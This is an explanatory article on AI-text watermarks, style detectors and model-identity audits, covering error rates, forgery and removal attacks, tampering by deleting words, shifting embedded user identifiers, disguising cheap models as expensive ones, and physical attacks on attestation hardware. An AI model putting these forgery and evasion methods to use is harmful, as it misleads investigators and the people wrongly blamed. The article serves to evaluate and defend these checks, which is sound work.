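With these error rates, half the flags are wrong when about one text in 81 comes from the model.

The test is 80 times as likely to flag the model's text as other text, so a flag multiplies the odds that the model wrote the text by 80. If the software firm's invoices and other evidence gave even odds that the pharmacy email came from the model, a flag would raise them to 80 to 1. If the starting odds were 1 to 99, a flag would raise them only to 80 to 99.

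Editing makes a flag less informative because it lowers the detection rate without changing the false positive rate. OpenAI measured a detection rate of 17% after synonyms replaced a quarter of the words. At that rate, a flag multiplies the odds that the text came from the model by only 17. If 100 of the 10,000 texts came from the model and all 100 had been edited that much, the test would correctly flag 17 of them and wrongly flag 99 of the others.

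Anthropic's key shows how unusual a text's score would be if Claude had nothing to do with the text. Turning that into a probability of Claude's involvement requires a base rate, so the key alone is strictly not enough to answer the question "What is the likelihood this was partly written by Claude?", although Anthropic says the key can be used to answer it.

### Trying one text against many keys

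Each company that marks text has its own key, so an investigator who has no idea where a text came from may want to try several. If an unmarked text has a 1% chance of matching each of 20 independent keys, the chance that it matches at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The investigator would then have a company's name and a test with a stated error rate of 1%, and could easily overlook the other 19 attempts.

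To keep the overall false positive rate at 1%, each test would need a rate of about 0.05%. If scores follow a normal distribution, a test that detects 80% of marked texts at a 1% false positive rate would detect only about 45% at 0.05%.

Testing many texts with one key causes the same problem. A teacher who checks 300 honestly written essays at a 1% false positive rate should expect about three to be flagged.

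### Why one error rate can be calculated and the other can't

A provider draws its watermark key at random, so it can calculate how often unmarked text will get a high score by luck.

Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* gives the calculation for a scheme like SynthID-Text. In human text, each g-value is a fair coin toss between 0 and 1. With n tokens and m tournament rounds, the test converts the average g-value into a number of standard deviations above one half:

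z = (average g − ½) / √(1/(4mn))

For 400 tokens and 30 rounds, one standard deviation is about 0.0046. A false positive rate of 1% therefore requires an average of about 0.511, and a rate of one in a million requires about 0.522. Repeated phrases make the formula inexact, so a provider should check the threshold on real text.

A style classifier has no random key, and its errors depend on how people write. No formula predicts that, so researchers have to collect human texts and count the classifier's mistakes. These errors are likely to be more common than a watermark detector's because, as the blogger Goedecke explains, a person is much more likely to write like Claude by accident than to match a secret watermark.

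A chance match with a watermark key doesn't make the writer's next essay more likely to match. At a 1% false positive rate, an honest writer would have both essays in a pair flagged only about once in 10,000 pairs. A style classifier may flag the same person repeatedly for the same habits, so a second flag from a classifier adds much less evidence than a second flag from a watermark test.

The watermark calculation doesn't cover an essay that quotes a long answer from Claude, because the quotation carries a real watermark. Two essays that quote the same answer would both match, but the second match would add almost no evidence.

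The calculation also doesn't measure how many marked texts the test will find. A provider can set a 1% false positive rate for a 50-token message, but the test would miss most marked messages of that length. According to UNU, the EU's code on marking AI content excludes texts under 200 tokens.

### Commercial detectors

The best-known commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, have done well in recent independent tests on clearly human text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran both on 200 human texts from RAID, a public collection that includes research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles, and neither flagged any. With no errors in 200 texts, the actual false positive rate could still be about 1.5%. It could be higher on other kinds of writing, especially if the companies used RAID to develop their products.

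*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both detectors rarely labelled these essays "AI", but each also has a "mixed" label for texts that it attributes partly to AI. When the researchers counted that label and accepted lower-confidence results, GPTZero's false positive rate for essays rose about tenfold. Pangram's rate was also much higher with "mixed" included. A university that treats "mixed" as evidence of cheating therefore can't rely on the low error rate for "AI".

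The detectors also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) took 500 articles that an older version of Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 500 that it had labelled human, and ran GPTZero on all of them, counting "mixed" results as AI. GPTZero labelled 108 of the first group human and 10 of the second group AI. One of the detectors must have been wrong about many of these 118 articles, but the comparison doesn't show which one.

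All these results concern whether an AI wrote a text, and not which company's AI it was.

### Non-native writers

Liang and colleagues (2023), cited in *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026), found that detectors were more likely to label English text as AI-generated when a non-native speaker had written it. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because native and non-native speakers may also write about different subjects or for different purposes.

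To get around this, Park and colleagues compared two versions of the same documents. They used 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, before and after native speakers at a professional editing service had revised them. One of the three works for Wordvice, the service that supplied the manuscripts. They ran 13 publicly available detectors, which did not include Pangram or GPTZero. These are some of the false positive rates for documents from 2018 to 2022, nearly all from before ChatGPT:

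| Detector | Original manuscript | After human editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Park and colleagues used each detector as its developers supplied it. The rates near 100% are probably due at least partly to default thresholds that don't suit academic prose, but they are still a warning to anyone who downloads a detector and trusts its verdicts.

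Revision by a native speaker lowered MAGE's false positive rate, by 9 or 13 percentage points (the paper gives both figures), but Fast-DetectGPT flagged more of the manuscripts after editing. Both rates should have fallen if detectors simply penalised non-native English, so some detectors seem to penalise polished writing instead. The study had no comparison group of native writers, so it can't show how much worse non-native writers fare overall.

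These findings don't carry over directly to watermarks. Nemecek and colleagues explain that style detectors tend to flag text that a language model can easily predict, and a limited vocabulary makes text easier to predict. Plain English is no more likely than elaborate English to match a watermark key.

Watermark tests could still affect people unequally, partly because some need more help from AI with their English. Detection rates may also differ between languages, as they did in evaluations across 11 languages cited by Nemecek and colleagues. Li Xiang, lead author on OpenAI's textGrain paper, told 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, that settings tuned on English can't simply be reused for Chinese.

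### When the true source isn't on the list

A typical style classifier scores each model on its list and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, leaving no probability for unlisted models. If it gives ChatGPT 90%, the text looks much more like ChatGPT's than like any other listed model's, but it may still have come from an unlisted model.

Sun and colleagues' classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT when Grok wasn't on its list. Suppose an investigator gives such a classifier 200 answers from each company's model, and it recognises 97% of ChatGPT's own answers. It would name ChatGPT correctly for 194 answers and wrongly for about 166 of Grok's. Even if it made no other mistakes, 46% of its ChatGPT verdicts would be wrong. An accuracy figure measured only on listed models would not include these errors, so it would not warn the investigator about them.

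Adding an "unknown" option helps, but it requires a cutoff for how closely a text must match a known model. A stricter cutoff makes the classifier name the wrong model less often, but also makes it reject more genuine texts that are slightly unusual. LLMmap's check for a missing model was wrong almost 18% of the time, even though the investigator could choose the questions. The check would probably be harder with a single disputed email.

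A watermark test avoids this problem because it doesn't have to name a source. Text from a model that doesn't use the key should match it only by chance. But a negative result gives no clue to the real source. Anthropic says its test can't tell whether a different AI wrote the text, even if that AI has its own watermark.

### Human writing that a model has edited

Sometimes people draw the wrong conclusion from a real mark. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* gives the example of a scientist who isn't a native English speaker and asks Claude to put their own hard-won ideas into fluent English. The scientist's paper would carry the same kind of mark as a list of productivity tips Claude wrote from scratch.

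It is less clear how much editing leaves a detectable mark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reports Anthropic's warning that Claude's mark may show up in human text that Claude only proofread, formatted or translated. But Anthropic later said that a few corrections to grammar and punctuation may be too little to register.

The two statements are compatible, because the result depends on how many real choices Claude makes. When a model corrects a text, it mostly copies the existing words, so the key can influence almost none of the output. Under Aaronson's rule, the threshold for a 400-token text is 448 at a 1% false positive rate. If the edit involved 20 fifty-fifty choices, the expected score would be 410, and the test would flag the text about 3% of the time. With 100 such choices, the expected score would be 450, and the test would flag it slightly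 more than half the time. A translation may carry as strong a mark as text that the model composed itself.

Now suppose a school allows students to edit with AI but not to have it write their essays. Of 1,000 essays, Claude wrote 50 and heavily edited 200, and students wrote the other 750 without it. If the test finds the mark in 95% of the first group and half of the second, and wrongly flags 1% of the third, the school would get about 156 flags:

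- about 48 for essays that Claude wrote,
- 100 for essays that students wrote and Claude edited,
- about 8 for essays that Claude never touched.

If the school punished everyone with a flagged essay, more than two-thirds of those students would have followed the rules. Only about 8 of them would have been flagged by a false positive in the usual sense, so eliminating false positives would barely help.

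Anthropic's documentation, which the copyright research centre CREATe quotes, describes a detected mark as "not fully conclusive". According to 樊, OpenAI states that its mark can't show how much of a text is human work and how much is AI. Li explains that the test measures only the relationship between the words and the key, so it can't show which ideas matter in the text or who thought of them.

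Earp and three colleagues go further in *Watermarks are not the solution* (2026), arguing that even perfect detection might be a poor guide to how much intellectual work a person had done. That seems right for academic papers, where getting a result can take years longer than writing it up. It matters less where the wording is in dispute. But if the pharmacy's customer wrote down a pharmacist's spoken advice and asked Claude to tidy it up, a positive test wouldn't show whether Claude introduced the dangerous sentence or copied it from the customer's notes.

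Style detectors can also misidentify the source when AI has only edited a text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of published abstracts after light AI editing, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. These flags are correct as evidence that AI was involved, but most are errors if they are taken to mean that AI wrote the abstract.

### Genuine outputs without a valid record

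Chance errors are negligible for signatures, attestations and sound cryptographic proofs, but people can still make clerical mistakes. If someone publishes a list with the wrong product name beside a model's weight hash, everyone who checks that model's attestation against the list will name the wrong model, even though the signature is valid.

The more common problem is a genuine output that has no valid record. OpenAI says its tool may find no signal in a file that one of its models made because the file predates the signals, came from an unsupported product, or lost its signed record during an upload or conversion. Attestations can go missing for similar reasons.

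A missing document is therefore informative only if almost every genuine output has one. Suppose customers keep a valid document for just 2% of an attested service's replies. The other 98% of genuine replies would lack one, so an investigator could infer almost nothing from its absence. If the service instead stored documents for 99.9% of replies, a missing document would multiply the odds against the reply being genuine by 1,000.

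### Figures that providers haven't published

The Next Web (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had published nothing about false positives or missed watermarks. In September, Nemecek and colleagues found that no company with a deployed text watermark had disclosed how it calibrated its detector. OpenAI published more in October, but its 1% false positive rate is a target rather than a count of errors on human writing. Rijo reports that OpenAI planned to add details to its technical report over the following weeks and kept the detector off the public web partly because of the risk of false positives.

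For a teacher or an editor, the most useful missing figure may be how often a detector flags human writing that the provider's own model has corrected, polished or translated. Nemecek and colleagues say published error rates on such mixed text are sparse because the usual calculation assumes the text has no mark. They also want error rates for different languages and groups of users. They argue that providers are choosing not to publish much of the missing evidence, since it would take few resources to produce.

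Providers could also publish the share of tested texts that their detectors flag. If that share is s, anyone who knew the two error rates for those texts could estimate the base rate:

b = (s − f) / (d − f)

A detector might catch 80% of a model's texts and wrongly flag 1% of other texts. If it flagged 8.9% of all the texts it checked, about 10% would have come from the model, and roughly nine flags in ten would be right. If it flagged only 1.8%, about 1% would have come from the model, and more than half the flags would be wrong.

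## Can the evidence be forged?

A false positive rate describes texts by people who aren't trying to match the key, so it doesn't cover someone who wants a dangerous answer to look like Claude's, whether to win a claim against the pharmacy or to embarrass Anthropic. That person may not need to fake the watermark, since a text that Claude only translated carries a real one. Researchers have also tested whether a forger can make a text that a model never wrote pass as that model's work.

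### Learning a watermark from marked text

Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, forged the watermarks of several red-and-green-list schemes after collecting marked answers from a model. They knew how each scheme worked, but had no key, detector or unmarked answers from the model. The queries would have cost less than $50 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024. On average, more than 80% of the attempts succeeded, including attempts on a scheme other researchers had considered safe.

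The success rate depends on how well written the forged text has to be. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a forgery method that also has access to the scores a model gives to candidate tokens. The detector accepted 98% to 100% of the forged texts, but only 47% to 64% were both accepted and well written.

SynthID-Text is harder to forge. In *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) ran the 2024 attack on a copy of Llama-2-7B that they had marked with SynthID-Text. They counted a forgery as successful if it read well and passed a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1%. With 30,000 queries to learn from, 4% of the forgeries succeeded, rising to 15% with 90,000 queries, though the latter rate fell to 5% against SynthID-Text's trained detector. They hadn't adapted the attack to SynthID-Text, so a more specialised attack might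 do better.

Much of the protection against forgery comes from how many preceding tokens determine each random number. Using more tokens cut the forgery rate against a red-and-green-list scheme from 82% to 15%, because a forger has to see far more text before the same sequences recur. But it also makes the mark easier to remove. An ordinary paraphrasing program removed SynthID-Text's mark from more than 90% of texts about 1,000 tokens long, compared with 2% and 26% for two red-and-green-list schemes.

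A 4% success rate may be enough for a forger who needs only one convincing text. If attempts succeed independently, 50 attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one success. However, a forger without a detector can't tell which attempt succeeded.

A provider may also be able to recognise forgeries. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) found in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* that when forgers learn a watermark from samples, their texts often differ from genuine watermarked text. These forgers have seen many examples of common word sequences but very few of rare ones, so their imitation is uneven. Jovanović and colleagues tested for such differences in 2,000 attempts to forge SynthID-Text. Their test had a high detection rate, and its actual false positive rate matched the intended one.

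The test needs enough text to reveal a pattern. The pharmacy email has only about 400 tokens, so passing the test would probably be weak evidence that the email was genuine. The test would be more useful against someone who forged hundreds of product reviews, because the provider could examine them together.

### Reversing the meaning of a genuine text

A forger can also take a genuine marked answer and change a few words. Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) named this piggyback spoofing in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*. The forger needs only one marked text. In an example from *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025), edits turned a passage of praise into harsh criticism but lowered the share of green words only from 95% to 85%.

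Suppose the pharmacy's assistant wrote that the customer should not take the two medicines together, and the customer deleted "not". If each random number depends on the two preceding tokens, the deletion affects about three scores out of 400. Under Aaronson's rule, the expected total in the earlier example would fall from 500 to about 498, still far above the threshold of 448. A test for imitation wouldn't detect the edit either, because nearly all of the watermark is genuine.

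Pang and colleagues found that the better a watermark survives editing, the more harmful words someone can insert without losing it. A watermark that survives a corrected typo will usually also survive the deletion of a "not", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks*, try to solve this by putting two watermarks in the same text. One depends only on the preceding token and survives light editing. The other depends on all the preceding text, so a change disrupts it from that point onwards. If the detector finds the first watermark but not the second, it flags the text as altered. At a 1% false positive rate, its detection rate for altered texts was more than 66 percentage points higher than that of the best of four ordinary watermarks.

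The detector still can't distinguish a corrected typo from a missing "not". It should also do worse when the change comes late in the text, because less of the second mark follows it. In the pharmacy case, a report of tampering would at least be a good reason to ask the provider for the original reply.

### How much a public detector helps an attacker

Providers usually keep their detectors private for fear that attackers would use them to guide changes to a text. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, measured how much an attacker would gain from access to a detector. They compared four levels of access: no detector, one that answers yes or no, one that returns a p-value, and one that returns a score for every token. The removal attacks started with watermarked answers from Qwen2.5-7B, averaging 360 tokens, and the forgery attacks started with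 human answers averaging 220 tokens. The detector's false positive rate was 0.1%.

These are the success rates against Aaronson's rule with a single key:

| Attack | No detector | Yes-or-no detector | Token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removal by changing 10% of words | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Forgery by rephrasing | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Forgery by changing 10% of words | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |

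Token scores helped even more with forging red and green lists, where rephrasing succeeded 78.6% of the time. A p-value gives an attacker nearly the same information as token scores but requires at least twice as many queries, so limiting queries would be a practical defence. A yes-or-no answer barely helped forgers. It helped attackers remove watermarks mainly by letting them stop sooner, which left the text closer to the original.

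Milis and colleagues then tested a compromise in which the provider marks text with two keys, as in Meta's first TextSeal scheme, but publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other private. In genuine marked text, the two keys should give similar scores. A forger who relies on the public detector raises only the public score, so the provider can test the text with both keys combined and then check whether the two scores are out of balance.

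Splitting the mark makes the public detector less sensitive. The public detector found the mark in 91% of unaltered marked answers, compared with 98.3% for the combined test.

The next table shows the results of running 1,000 human answers through these tests. The forger could see the public detector's token scores but didn't account for the balance check.

| Change to the human answers | Accepted by the public detector | Accepted by the combined test | Also passed the balance check |
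|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of words | 563 | 228 | 184 |
| 20% of words | 993 | 849 | 188 |
| 40% of words | 999 | 997 | 0 |
| Rephrasing, at one strong setting | 954 | 754 | 204 |

When the forger changed a fifth of the words, the provider's private tests caught about 81% of the forgeries that fooled the public detector. Changing more words strengthened the public detector's score but also increased the imbalance, so the balance check caught every remaining forgery when 40% of the words were changed. The check wrongly reported forgery in 0.17% of 5,992 genuine marked answers.

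Forgers who knew about the balance check did better. Up to 44.7% of their texts passed both private tests, though they needed at least a p-value from the public detector. At that rate, a provider that publishes p-values or token scores cannot treat a positive result as proof.

The split made less difference to removal because attackers who rephrased text without a detector already defeated the provider's tests about 80% of the time. Attackers who had detailed scores and allowed for the balance check succeeded 98.7% of the time.

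The balance check also misses some forgeries. Deleting "not" from a genuine answer weakens both marks about equally, so the altered answer would probably pass. The check doesn't catch forgers who learn both marks from a collection of answers either. They succeeded with most texts when each random number depended on two preceding tokens, but with at most 3% of texts when it depended on three.

These results support limiting a public detector's output to yes or no, at least for schemes like the ones tested. Milis and colleagues used small open models that they had watermarked themselves, and didn't test textGrain, which OpenAI had released days earlier. Anthropic's promised public detection API would therefore need its own test.

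### Unforgeable and public-key watermarks

Some cryptographers want to make a watermark as hard to forge as a digital signature. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, describe a scheme with two guarantees:

- Unforgeability: nobody can feasibly write a text that the detector accepts unless it is close to something the model really produced.
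- Recoverability: whenever the detector finds the mark, it also identifies the original text.

Unforgeability wouldn't stop the customer from changing "unsafe" to "safe", because the altered answer is still close to the original. Recoverability would expose the change by producing the original.

The trade-off is weaker robustness. Lin and colleagues prove their guarantees for token substitutions. The proof doesn't cover insertions or deletions, because these move every later token to a new position. People routinely make such edits when they shorten or correct a text.

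Other cryptographic schemes have greater drawbacks. Milis and colleagues report that one approach works only if an unbroken stretch of text survives, and that another is impractical to build for low-entropy text. Feng and colleagues describe a scheme called Bileve, whose signature can fail even on unedited text because the detector may split the words into different tokens. Bileve also raised perplexity about sixfold. Milis and colleagues conclude that no cryptographic scheme is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once.

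*DHMARK* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) combines public checking with a statistical test. The provider signs a short record, and the text carries many small pieces of evidence for that record. Anyone can add up the evidence using public information, and the check can succeed even if editing has destroyed some of it. With 30 prompts per setting, the detector accepted every unedited text and at least 29 of 30 after each of eight kinds of editing or reuse. It accepted none of the 30 unmarked texts, but with so small a sample the actual false positive rate could still be about 10%.

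DHMARK's guarantee is fairly narrow. A forger can't invent a record that the provider never signed, but can copy a marked passage into a different document. Fu and colleagues also don't guarantee that it stops a forger who uses the public test to fit new text to an existing record. This gap would matter in the pharmacy case, where the customer might get a genuine record by asking the assistant a harmless question.

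### Shifting a mark to another user

Forging a multi-bit watermark could do more harm, because the message it carries may identify a particular customer. Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda (2026), in *Pin It on Anyone*, rewrote marked texts so that the detector would read a different account identifier. They tested five published schemes on four models. With the MPAC scheme and identifiers of 8 or 16 bits, the detector read exactly the identifier they had chosen in 96% to 100% of texts.

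The attacker didn't need the key or the detector, but did need a good deal of other access:

- one or more accounts whose embedded identifiers the attacker knew,
- the model without its watermark,
- the full next-token probabilities from both the accounts and the unmarked model.

An attacker needed only one account to defeat one scheme. The tests used 8 or 12 accounts to forge arbitrary identifiers under MPAC, and RSBH failed only against larger groups of accounts. Batorski and colleagues consider the attack a direct threat to open models, whose unmarked versions anyone can download, and an insider threat to closed ones. A provider could make the attack harder by hiding the identifiers, using a different key for each account, or withholding the probabilities.

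The rewriting also changed the content. AI judges rated the rewritten text's faithfulness to the original between 2.3 and 3.2 out of 5, compared with 3.1 to 3.6 for ordinary paraphrases. Such changes might ruin a forgery that has to preserve exact medical advice, but they would matter less for spam or abuse.

Anthropic says Claude's mark contains nothing about the user, so there would be no user identifier for this attack to change. If a provider did embed account identifiers, the software firm could reasonably object to a finding based on the identifier alone. Batorski and colleagues warn against treating a decoded identifier as conclusive.

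### Making one model pass as another

A dishonest provider may want a cheap model to pass as an expensive one. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, trained small models to imitate larger ones from the same family. They assumed that the provider controlled the small model's weights and had access to the larger model. They also assumed it knew how the customer's test worked and what kind of questions it used, but not the exact questions.

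They used three pairs of models, from the Gemma, Qwen2 and Phi-3 families. The table shows how often each test accepted a model as the larger one:

| Test | Small model, unaltered | Small model, trained to imitate | Genuine larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap's fixed queries | 4–12% | 76–95% | 81–92% |
| A style classifier based on Sun and colleagues' method | 7–29% | 59–71% | 77–99% |
| Model Equality Testing, which compares many answers with reference answers | 7–43% | 23–60% | 97–100% |

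LLMmap was the easiest to fool, probably because it relies on a few specialised questions. This supports keeping the queries private, although Zhang and colleagues argue that a credible audit should publish its methods.

Two of the tests were harder to pass when the impostor imitated a model from a different family. In two such experiments, LLMmap accepted the impostor 0% and 6% of the time, and Model Equality Testing accepted it 33% and 7% of the time. The style classifier accepted it more than 95% of the time in both experiments.

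The imitators sounded like the larger models without becoming as capable. The altered Gemma model solved 8.7% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 49.6% for the model it imitated. A customer could therefore catch some impostors by testing ability as well as style. The gap was much smaller for Phi-3, at 78.0% and 85.5%, so ability tests wouldn't always work. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack only on small, older models, not on frontier-scale ones.

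Forging the style of a single text may take less effort. When the small models were given five answers from the larger model, with no retraining, the style classifier accepted their rewritten answers 23% to 71% of the time. An investigator should therefore give little weight to a style match if the person who supplied the text had a reason to fake it. Finlayson and colleagues' output-probability signature would be much harder to imitate, but checking for it requires probabilities that the email doesn't contain.

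### Physical attacks on attestation

An attestation is only as trustworthy as the secret key inside the chip. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap, an attack that extracted such a key from a server running SGX, an Intel TEE. The equipment cost less than $1,000, but the attacker needed physical access to the server's memory hardware.

Later that month, the TEE.fail attack extended the threat to servers with newer DDR5 memory, including machines that use Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The researchers also showed that stolen keys could undermine attestation for Nvidia GPUs, so an operator could run an AI model without the protection and still present evidence that seemed valid. Another attack from the same autumn, Battering RAM, also required physical access and used a device costing about $50 against Intel and AMD servers with older DDR4 memory.

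Intel and AMD replied that their TEEs are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. AMD said it did not plan to release fixes, and Intel advised customers to keep servers in physically secure places. Nvidia also said physical controls could reduce the risk.

That answer is reasonable when the threat is a remote hacker or a customer who wants to fake a reply, but much less reassuring when the suspect is the company that runs the machines, as in model substitution. A provider that rents servers from a large cloud company would normally need that company's help to reach the hardware. But a key stolen from any accepted machine could sign for a computation run elsewhere, so the verifier should also check that the attesting chip belongs to a known data centre.

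### The cryptography statement of December 2026

Someone who could break the signature scheme could forge signed evidence without access to a server. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

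The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so it is unknown whether the weaknesses affect attestation signatures. Intel's and AMD's current attestation systems use elliptic-curve signatures, which are not part of the post-quantum standards. The weaknesses could therefore affect them, but this isn't evidence that they do. The same is true of other signed records that use older algorithms.

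If a signature algorithm did fail, old records would become doubtful too, because a forger could sign a new record and backdate it. A provider can limit this risk by regularly depositing hashes of its records with an independent party. A record whose hash was deposited before the weakness could be exploited would remain good evidence, as long as the hash function was still sound.

### Testing the systems in use

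The watermark studies described here used models that researchers ran and watermarked themselves. Measuring how easily someone could forge the marks in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would require the providers to let independent teams attack the deployed systems. The teams should have a stated budget and the same account limits as ordinary customers, and should attempt forgeries both with and without a detector. They should report how many forgeries read well, how many pass, and how many the provider then recognises as forged.

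Edits to genuine answers need a separate test, because the watermark in the edited text is real. That test should measure how often the provider can find the original reply and show what changed.

For attestation, independent laboratories would need to repeat the physical attacks on current chips and check whether verifiers reject keys known to be stolen. No one can settle whether the newly announced weaknesses matter until the companies or a government agency name the affected algorithms.

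## What audits can rely on

An auditor can test many outputs rather than rely on one disputed email. The pharmacy's software firm could send the provider hundreds of questions to check whether it serves the model it advertises. A regulator could do much the same to check whether the provider marks its outputs as the law requires.

### Comparing an API with a reference copy

To check for model substitution, an auditor can run a trusted copy of the advertised model and statistically compare many of its answers with the API's. Word-for-word comparison doesn't work, even when the sampling is set so that the model should always pick its most likely token. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this setting on 100 questions. The answers from commercial APIs never exactly matched those from local copies of the same models, probably because of differences in hardware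 and software.

Model Equality Testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed in 2024, compares answers to the same prompts. For each pair of answers, it counts the positions where both have the same token. It then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (average matches within the API's answers) + (average matches within the reference answers) − 2 × (average matches between the two sets)

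If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. Suppose 50-token answers match at 12 positions on average within each set, but at only 9 between the sets. The result is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9), or 6. To find out whether 6 is unusually large, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates. If only 8 of 1,000 shuffles give 6 or more, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

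This test usually asks the same question several times, which a dishonest provider might notice. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that sends each question to the API only once, so its traffic looks like an ordinary user's:

1. The auditor gets one answer from the API and 100 from the reference model.
2. The auditor scores every answer by how highly the reference model ranked its tokens. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks, so an answer made up entirely of first choices scores 0.
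3. The auditor works out where the API's answer falls among the other 100. If it scores higher than 73 of them, its percentile is 0.73.
4. After 100 questions, the auditor checks whether the percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the API runs the same model, its answer is just one more draw from that model and is equally likely to fall anywhere. A substitute will tend to choose words that the reference model ranks differently, so the percentiles bunch together. Zhu and colleagues measure the bunching with the Cramér–von Mises statistic, where n is the number of questions and rᵢ is the i-th smallest percentile:

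ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

With four questions, the evenly spread percentiles 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 give about 0.02. The percentiles 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 give 0.61, and a value that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

### Which substitutions the tests catch

Auditors can usually detect a completely different model with a style classifier like Sun and colleagues'. Quantisation, which means storing a model's weights with fewer bits, is much harder to detect. When Cai and colleagues tested such classifiers on four models and their 8-bit versions, the classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than guessing. Ability tests didn't help much either. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its 8-bit version 77.8%. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

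A customer who is given a substitute this similar is still not getting the model they paid for. The substitution may do little harm to average quality, but Cai and colleagues warn that quantisation could affect a model's safety in ways that a knowledge test would miss.

Model Equality Testing did only slightly better. On smaller models, it detected the 8-bit version less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from that version. It worked better on larger models, but when the provider mixed the two versions and only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit one, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false positive rate.

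Mixing is so effective because MMD² shrinks with the square of the substitute's share of the answers. If the substitute supplies 20% of them, MMD² falls to 4% of its full value, and the auditor needs roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the substitution.

Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests on the same budget of 100 API answers. They varied the substitute's share from none to all and averaged the detection rates, at a false positive rate of 5%:

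| Substitute | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 39.2% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 13.2% | 15.8% |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 4.9% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 4.9% | 4.3% |

The rank-based test was better at detecting 4-bit versions, but neither test could reliably detect 8-bit ones. The rank-based test was much more sensitive to hidden instructions that told a model to ignore its safety rules, with averages between 86% and 90%. It could also detect a model fine-tuned on just 500 examples.

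Zhu and colleagues then tried both tests on commercial services. Both found that Llama-3.2-3B's answers differed from the reference copy's in at least 94% of trials at Nebius and Novita. Different serving software or settings could also cause this, so the result doesn't show that either company had swapped the model. With Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's service, Model Equality Testing found a difference in every trial. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer, and restoring it cut the rate to 21%.

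Audit tests can flag an honest copy of a model more often than their nominal false positive rate. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same Llama model on a different type of GPU, the rank-based test flagged it in 9.4% of trials and Model Equality Testing in 14.2%, although the nominal rate for both was 5%. An auditor should therefore test several honest set-ups before accusing anyone.

The rank-based test requires the reference model's own token rankings, so it works only for open models. It also hasn't been tried against a provider that knows how it works. Model Equality Testing requires only text, so an auditor who distrusts a reseller of a closed model can compare the reseller's answers with ones bought from the original provider.

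### The audit of unofficial services

Auditors have good reason to check resellers. In the audit of 17 unofficial "shadow" APIs that Guan cites, many endpoints failed a fingerprint check, and performance differed from that of the official models by up to 47%. Some of the 187 papers that used these services may therefore have published results about the wrong model.

Some endpoints passed the identity check but behaved differently from the official model. The auditors concluded that providers should offer simple official endpoints where researchers could confirm a model's identity. This would require far less of a provider than attesting every reply.

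### Why Cai and colleagues turn to hardware

Log-probabilities are the best software evidence in the tests by Cai and colleagues, because even quantisation changes them. But they also vary a little between honest copies on different GPUs. Many providers share few or none. Of 11 services they surveyed in March 2025, four returned no log-probabilities and the others at most 20 per token. A dishonest provider could also return genuine values only when it suspected an audit.

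All these tests are vulnerable because the provider chooses what the auditor sees. Cai and colleagues therefore favour trusted execution environments (TEEs), where the attestation comes from the machine that handled the request.

Only the provider can install a TEE, though. If it refuses, auditors can use only the statistical tests, which are good enough to decide which services to investigate but usually not to prove that a provider cheated.

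### What EU law requires

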